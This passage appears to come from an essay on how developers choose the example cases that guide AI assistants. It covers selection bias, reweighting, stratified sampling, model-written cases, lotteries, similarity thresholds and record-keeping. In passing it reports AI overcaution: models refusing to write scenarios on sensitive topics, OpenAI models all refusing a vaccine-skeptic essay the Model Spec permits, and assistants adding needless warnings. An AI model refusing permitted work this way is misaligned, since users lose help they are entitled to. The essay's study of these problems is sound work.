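Few people now object to the NAACP's choice of cases, although it wanted a particular result and planned the order of its cases to get it. Its opponents knew what it was doing and had their own lawyers, and the judges could refuse to take the next step. This kind of influence is more troubling when the people affected don't know about it, can't challenge it, or when the person choosing the cases has something to gain.

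The Supreme Court usually gives no reasons for refusing a case, and nobody can appeal the refusal. But the disputes it turns away have already produced public opinions in lower courts, so Beim and Rader could compare the questions it answered with those it didn't. The Oversight Board publishes totals for its appeals, so anyone can see that bullying is common among them but rare among its decisions. Outsiders can study how both bodies select cases because they know something about the cases that weren't selected.

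AI companies disclose less about this. OpenAI publishes successive versions of its Model Spec, so readers can see when an example appears, changes or disappears. It also says it prefers examples near a decision boundary, and readers can criticise an example that seems too easy on that basis. But OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the examples it considered and dropped, so readers can't tell whether it left one out because it was redundant, because staff disagreed, or because the verdict would have looked bad.

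Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining its reasons than on giving verdicts about particular requests, though Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Readers can dispute the constitution's reasons, but of two people who accept all of them, one could still draw the line on lock-picking at 5 and the other at 8. The cases Anthropic uses in training may do more to settle where the line falls, and there seems to be no public account of how it picks them.

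Both companies also have an interest in the outcome. A refusal can lose a customer, and a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit. These interests give outsiders reason to want more evidence than the companies' good intentions, even if both chose their examples honestly. The published examples alone can't provide that evidence.

### Are rules any better?

A curator might say that people who write rules have just as much power, since someone who can write "refuse every question above 5" doesn't need to arrange cases to get that result. Cases may even be easier to inspect than rules. A person with no legal training can read a request and say whether the verdict seems right, but may not know what "exercise appropriate caution" will mean in practice.

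The two curators' questions about locks show how far this defence succeeds. A vague rule conceals more than either collection does. "Refuse questions that are too risky" could mean a line at 5 or at 8, and nothing in the rule shows which. A reader of the first collection can at least see that it has no questions between 3 and 7. Because the assistant's line is in the middle of that gap, it can't be more than 2 points from the judges' line.

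A precise rule does better than either collection. If the first curator had written "refuse every question above 5", the judges would have objected, because they would answer questions up to 6. Instead, they saw six cases and agreed with every verdict. An auditor who checked only those verdicts would find no errors in either collection.

Testing the assistants on new questions would reveal more. If the questions were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the first assistant would disagree with the judges about 10% of the time and the second about 20%. A test of 20 random questions would have about a 12% chance of finding no disagreement for the first and a 1% chance for the second. But real users don't spread their questions evenly. If only 1 in 100 of their questions fell between 5 and 6, a test using 20 of their questions would miss the first assistant's mistake 82% of the time.

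Real requests also differ in many ways at once, so a reader can't find the gaps by checking one dimension. A collection of 1,000 cases about locks might seem thorough and still contain no tenant who has lost her keys, no landlord who wants to get in, and no locksmith. The judges could read and approve all 1,000 verdicts, and they would see the effect of the curator's choices only when someone showed them the assistant refusing to help such a tenant.

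## What can be done about gaps and skewed selection?

If a collection is meant to represent actual use, the most direct way to remove selection bias is to sample requests at random from an assistant's logs. Every request then has the same chance of being selected, so the curator's tastes can't skew the result. For example, a random sample of 1,000 questions about locks would almost certainly include some from tenants who had lost their keys.

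### Sampling from real use

Random sampling is much worse at filling gaps. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from survey research that each minor subgroup needs 20 to 50 examples. A curator would need verdicts on about 30,000 random requests to get 30 of a kind that makes up one in a thousand.

A *stratified* sample takes less work. The curator sorts the requests into groups, draws a chosen number from each, and records each group's share of use. But software has to do the sorting, because nobody can read millions of requests, and even a good classifier struggles with rare kinds. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are of a rare kind. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly adds 1% of the others will collect 900 real examples and 9,990 false ones. Thirty draws from that group would include only two or three of the right kind, so a person would have to sort the group again.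 *Policy Maps* reports a milder version of this problem. Its classifier found nearly all the messages that matched a given concept, but one of the researchers judged that about a third of the messages it picked out didn't belong.

Real requests are also private. Deleting names doesn't help much if a user describes her divorce, her job and her son's illness in a single message. A developer can ask permission, but people with embarrassing questions are less likely to give it. Suppose embarrassing requests make up 4% of use. If half of users agree to share ordinary requests and a tenth agree to share embarrassing ones, embarrassing requests will make up about 0.8% of the sample. The developer could instead have someone write a new request with the same important features. That protects the user better, but whoever rewrites the request decides which features were important.

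If a company is about to let its assistant spend users' money, its existing logs won't show how people will ask it to do that. Logs also reflect how the assistant already behaves. Users who have learned that it refuses questions about medicines may stop asking them, and a curator could then conclude that few people have such questions.

### Counting some cases more than others

If a collection is already skewed, a curator can correct the proportions by weighting each case by 1/s(x), the inverse of its selection probability. In the collection of 298 cases, the 200 controversial ones would count 100 times each and the 98 routine ones 10,000 times each, which matches the original totals of 20,000 and 980,000 requests.

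Weighting cases by how common they are in real use can greatly change the lesson drawn from a collection. Suppose an answer without a warning suits 90% of routine requests and 30% of contested ones. Someone who averaged over a collection with equal numbers of both would conclude that such answers suit 60% of requests. If 95% of real requests are routine, the correct figure is 87% (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30). A developer who believed the first figure might add warnings to many answers that don't need them.

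The same correction works in training. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what happens when a model is used on data unlike its training data, describes how to weight the model's error on each training example. The weight is how common the example is in use divided by how common it is in the training data. The average of these weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the model's error in use.

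Reweighting assumes that the right answer to a given request is the same in the collection as in use, so that only the proportions differ. Case collections can easily violate this assumption. If the curator picked the tidiest contested requests, giving contested requests the correct total weight still leaves the messy ones underrepresented. The curator would have to weight tidy and messy requests separately, which is possible only if the collection has some messy ones.

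Weighting cannot correct for a kind of request with a selection probability of zero, because the collection has no cases of it to weight. The curator can still calculate how much the omission could matter. If 5% of use is missing and plain answers suit 87% of the rest, then plain answers suit between 83% and 88% of all requests. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, but not if the missing 5% includes high-stakes requests such as questions about overdoses.

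When the selection probability is tiny but not zero, the estimate becomes unstable. By a standard approximation, the 298 cases are only about as informative after weighting as 102 random ones, because nearly all the weight falls on the 98 routine cases. The problem would be worse if Guo and Wolfe weighted OpenAI's test suite by use, because it has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, or two or three per clause. If one clause governed 10% of use, a single prompt could move the total score by 3 to 5 percentage points. They don't weight the suite, and for that reason they caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A curator can cap the largest weights to steady the estimate, but this brings back some of the bias.

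Often nobody knows the true proportions of different kinds of requests. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative called *distributionally robust optimisation*, in which a developer lists the mixes of requests that might arise and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them. This can lower accuracy on the mix that actually arises. Suppose one model handles 95% of routine requests and 60% of contested ones correctly, while another handles 88% and 80%. If contested requests could be anything from 2% to 50% of use, the first model's overall score could fall to 78% and the second's only to 84%, so the second is the safer choice. But if contested requests turn out to be 5% of use, the second model scores 88%, while the first would have scored 93%.

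Other methods in the survey train one model, find the examples it gets wrong, and give those more weight when training the next. This could help with neglected kinds of request. It could also do harm in a collection with unreliable verdicts, because a model may be marked wrong on a case where the panel made the mistake, and the method would then give that mistake more weight.

### Letting a model write the missing cases

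A language model can write new cases in seconds to fill the gaps around existing ones. To help decide which cases to write, Asudeh and colleagues' software looks for the smallest set that would fill the missing combinations of features. For example, one case about a teenager who asks about medicine in Spanish can fill three missing pairs of features. Finding the true minimum takes too long in large collections, so the software finds a good approximation.

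In the example that Feng and colleagues published, GPT-4 changed more than the one dimension it was supposed to vary, although they had assumed that this restriction would make the writing easy to control. In the seed case, the owner of a mobile game company asks an open question about what the company's legal strategy should be. In all three variations, the owner asks specifically about privacy or data protection law, advertising rules and user consent. The variations are therefore easier than the seed for a reason unrelated to the intended dimension, because the assistant no longer has to notice that privacy is a problem. Crowd workers could repair a nonsensical detail, but these questions make sense, so the workers would have no reason to change them.

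Machine-written cases can cover a much wider range of situations if the model starts from something broader than a single seed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests in which the two values conflict, as well as versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers identified 300,000 that were different enough to draw different behaviour from models.

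Even so, the scenarios reflect the tendencies of the models that wrote them. The researchers used three models because each tended to write about different topics. The users in the published examples also tend to make the conflict explicit. One asks for a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, and insists on no caveats. Another asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral. Real users often don't realise that their request involves a conflict. The list of values also can't include any that Claude never expresses.

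The most serious omission is cases about dangerous subjects. The models refused to write many of the scenarios on sensitive topics, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that genuine biological and chemical risks are under-represented as a result. A curator who relies on models that refuse such requests will get few cases about subjects such as nerve agents. People with the right expertise and permission would have to write the missing cases.

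### Looking for gaps on purpose

Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to find faults in written guidance. They reasoned that models trained on unclear guidance would fill in the gaps differently. They gave the scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus, one of the 12, wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated process placed all 12 answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high, which means that at least two models were 3 or more points apart. Of the 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

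Three models judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec to check whether disagreement pointed to real faults. All five broke the spec on the same scenario in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where their answers disagreed strongly. If several quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. A curator reviewing 1,000 scenarios would therefore find about 51 such cases by choosing scenarios with strong disagreement, compared with 11 by choosing at random.

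These numbers depend heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In the band with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of scenarios if failure required a majority of judges, but on 49.4% if it required only one. In one case, the judges split over a model that refused to retell a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One thought the refusal respected the user's real interests, while another thought users should be free to have their own family's writing rewritten as they like. Such a split is useful to a curator because it shows that the request needs a verdict, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret.

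Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement can also mislead in both directions. Models may differ because one is less capable or learned from an older version of the document, even if the current text is clear. And if every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, the contradiction produces no disagreement. In a possible example found by Zhang and colleagues, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, despite the Model Spec's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

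Such failures could add up. In the band with the least disagreement, all five models failed on 0.7% of scenarios. If 90% of scenarios were in that band and the other 10% were in the band with the most disagreement, the low-disagreement band would still contain 39% of the scenarios on which every model failed.

Xie and colleagues therefore examine the text of the Model Spec instead of the models' behaviour. They divided the August 2026 version into 405 rules, grouped related rules that have equal authority, and asked Claude Opus 5 to find pairs that conflict. To report a conflict, it had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document settles the matter. It reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers upheld five. Without these requirements, it reported 221, of which only three held up. When the researchers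 gave it the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, none of its reports held up under review.

One of the five reported inconsistencies involves a developer whose program needs only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the model should add no comment, and under another, it should point out false premises. This case is specific enough to rule on. Another of the five is less convincing. A parent who has put a child at risk asks the assistant to say that she isn't a bad mother. One rule says that the assistant *may* be polite to avoid making certain anxieties worse, and another forbids flattery. But an assistant can obey both by not using the permission, so the pair doesn't seem to meet the researchers' own definition of an inconsistency. OpenAI responded positively to the reports and began internal discussions, but that doesn't mean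 it agreed with all five.

This method finds places where two rules conflict. A coverage gap is usually a place where nothing applies, so the method would miss it. It also doesn't show whether anyone will ever ask for that translation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure that helps with the second problem. Models from different companies apply written rules to real conversations, and their disagreements are treated as signs of a gap instead of being settled by a vote. Models from the same family share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that a rule is clear.

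A person can also look for gaps directly. *Policy Maps* tested its tool, Policy Projector, with 12 AI safety experts at Apple. The tool maps requests and answers, and suggests topics that no existing category covers. The experts each spent about half an hour examining 400 emails and text messages and a model's summaries of them, and wrote 24 new policies in all. One expert noticed that a summary shouldn't leave out a threat, even a violent one, because the recipient needs to know about the danger.

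All 12 said that gaps were easier to find with the tool than in their normal work, though some still found it hard. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all 12 worked for the company that built the tool and no comparison group looked for gaps without it.

The researchers also tested the suggestions separately, using hostile conversations that people had sorted into 18 categories. They hid eight of the categories and checked how many the tool could recover. It found 40% on average in one run and 72.5% over three runs, close to the 78% expected if each run had an independent 40% chance of finding each category. But the tool repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories, perhaps because the researchers had asked it for harms and these seemed less obviously harmful. It can also help a curator find unlabelled topics in the data, but it can't identify topics missing from the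 collection.

### Letting other people choose

The 12 experts at Apple wrote 31 topics of their own. Only three ideas came up twice, and the other 25 appeared once each. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next topic would have about an 81% chance of being new (25/31). This figure is rough because each expert wrote several topics and the experts weren't a random sample. But it suggests that they had covered only a small part of the subject, even though they shared an employer and a profession, and people with different backgrounds would probably add more.

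A curator can ask people affected by an assistant to nominate cases. Night-shift nurses, wheelchair users and tenants know about situations that a lawyer in Seattle would never think of. Feng and colleagues suggest using Pol.is, an online platform for finding consensus, so that communities can write cases and vote on how relevant they are. *Policy Maps* describes a fictional scenario in which outsiders study a company's map and propose what it lacks, but the researchers did not try this.

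Voting on which cases are relevant can leave out those that matter mainly to small groups. If 20 of 1,000 voters are deaf, a case that matters a great deal to all of them may get 20 votes, while one that mildly interests half the others gets 490. The curator could reserve places for each group instead, but would then have to decide which groups count. Open nominations also favour people with time and organisation, so a trade association may send hundreds of cases while its members' customers send none.

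Drawing cases by lot prevents the curator from picking convenient ones. The curator publishes a numbered list of candidates, and a random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery, determines which go to the judges. Under this method, the two curators who chose questions about locks could not have moved the line by choosing the cases on either side of it.

Even with a lottery, someone has to compile the list of candidates. If a trade association sends in 900 of the 1,000 candidates, it will get about 90% of the places. Drawing a group first and then one of its cases would prevent that, but the curator would again have to decide which groups count. A lottery also removes the good effects of choice along with the bad. It would have given sub-Saharan Africa far fewer of the Oversight Board's decisions than the Board's own choices did. As a compromise, a curator could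 fill half the places by lottery, choose the rest, and explain those choices.

### When no precedent is close enough

Some requests will resemble no case in the collection, however well a curator chooses. In the experiment with Reddit moderators' decisions, the procedure used the nearest case even when the judge had rejected it as irrelevant. A *distance threshold* prevents such bad analogies, though it doesn't fill the gap. If the most similar case falls below a set level of similarity, the assistant ignores the precedents. It might instead apply a general principle, ask a question, give a cautious answer or pass the request to a person.

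A developer can set the threshold by collecting new requests with independent verdicts and measuring how often the nearest precedent gives the right answer at each level of similarity. The results might look like these invented figures for 1,000 requests.

| Minimum similarity | Requests decided by precedent | Wrong answers among them | Requests sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 950 | 114 | 50 |
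| 0.8 | 870 | 61 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 18 | 400 |

The best level depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with sending a request elsewhere. If sending a request elsewhere counts as 1 point and a wrong answer as 5, the totals are 620, 435 and 490, so 0.8 is best. If a wrong answer counts as 50, the total is lowest at 0.9. An assistant should therefore require a closer precedent for a question about drug doses than for one about cover letters. These totals assume the alternative makes no mistakes. But principles can conflict too, as Xie and colleagues found, so a developer should also measure how often the alternative goes wrong.

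Passing requests to people is the safest option and the most expensive. An assistant that receives a million requests a day and sends 13% of them to human reviewers would need about 1,350 reviewers, if each request took five minutes and each person worked eight hours a day. Most developers could do this only for the most serious topics. Responding cautiously costs less, but it can become permanent. Asudeh and colleagues describe how an early Google image recognition system labelled a black person as a gorilla because its training data had too few dark-skinned faces. Google quickly banned the label. This stopped the insult, but they think the better solution was to make sure the data had enough examples. Similarly, an assistant that responds cautiously to every unfamiliar request will never learn to handle them unless someone collects those requests and gets verdicts on them.

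A threshold also fails when a bad precedent looks close. The requests about a late husband's email and an ex-husband's email would pass a threshold of 0.9 on many measures of text similarity. The developer could also require the precedent to match the request on a short list of decisive facts, such as whether the account's owner is alive. Two close precedents with opposite verdicts could be treated as a gap, since either one alone would give the assistant false confidence.

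### Keeping a record of what was left out

Most of these corrections need information that curators seldom keep. Nobody can calculate a selection probability without knowing how many candidates the curator rejected. A useful record would therefore list each case's source, who chose it and how they edited it, along with the rejected candidates and the reason for each rejection.

Even simple counts would help. If the first curator's record showed 120 candidate questions about locks with a risk between 3 and 7, and 120 rejections, readers could see the gap and ask why it was there. The curator might have a good reason, such as the judges' limited time, but the judges who approved all six verdicts would at least know that they hadn't seen any of those questions.

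Some evidence suggests that publication attracts useful criticism. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's Model Spec because they considered it the only detailed public document of its kind at the time. Xie and colleagues chose it in 2026 partly because it was detailed and public, and they noticed that 126 of its 405 rules lacked the short labels that mark the other 279. OpenAI organises its test prompts by those labels, so a rule without one could easily go untested. However, the company that published the most also received the most criticism, which may discourage others from publishing.

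Each case also needs a review date. OpenAI says that most updates to the Model Spec follow public feedback, problems its staff notice, policy changes or new products. This works well for faults that somebody complains about, but guidance can also go out of date without causing any complaint. For example, the Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, which newer models learned to do in training. An unnecessary instruction does little harm, but a verdict based on a repealed law could do a lot. *Policy Maps* describes a hypothetical change history, like the ones programmers keep, where a colleague investigating a fault finds that someone has redefined a term since the rule was last edited. A scheduled review would give someone a reason to check for such changes before a fault appeared.

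Rejected cases may be private or dangerous, and a full list would help people looking for gaps to exploit. A developer could publish how many cases were rejected and why, and let an independent auditor read the cases. The public would have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting a curator whose rejections nobody has seen. The auditor should also check a random sample of the reasons, because a curator could label an embarrassing case "redundant" to justify leaving it out.

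### One collection or several?

Some of these remedies work against one another. The more closely a sample matches actual use, the fewer grave or hostile cases it contains. If 50 in every million requests are hostile, 1,000 random requests will probably include none. Adding hostile cases deliberately would fix that, but it would also make the collection a worse guide to everyday performance. Choosing cases by lottery reduces the curator's influence, but it also makes it harder for the curator to provide verdicts where mistakes would do serious harm. Open records let the public suggest corrections, but they also let attackers study the collection.

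The simplest solution is to divide the collection into parts that serve different purposes. Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 verdicts. Using all of them on a random sample would estimate a success rate of 87% to within about 2 percentage points, while a random sample of 400 would estimate it to within about 3. The smaller sample would leave 600 verdicts, which could go to 200 grave situations, 200 close cases, and 200 hostile requests mixed with harmless ones that resemble them.

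The developer should then report a separate score for each part, because an average over all 1,000 cases would not reflect any situation that people actually face. Only the score on the random part can serve as an estimate of everyday performance. An assistant looking for a precedent can search the other parts as well, provided that they include enough harmless cases that resemble the hostile ones. Otherwise, the closest match for the tenant who has lost her keys will be a case about a burglar.
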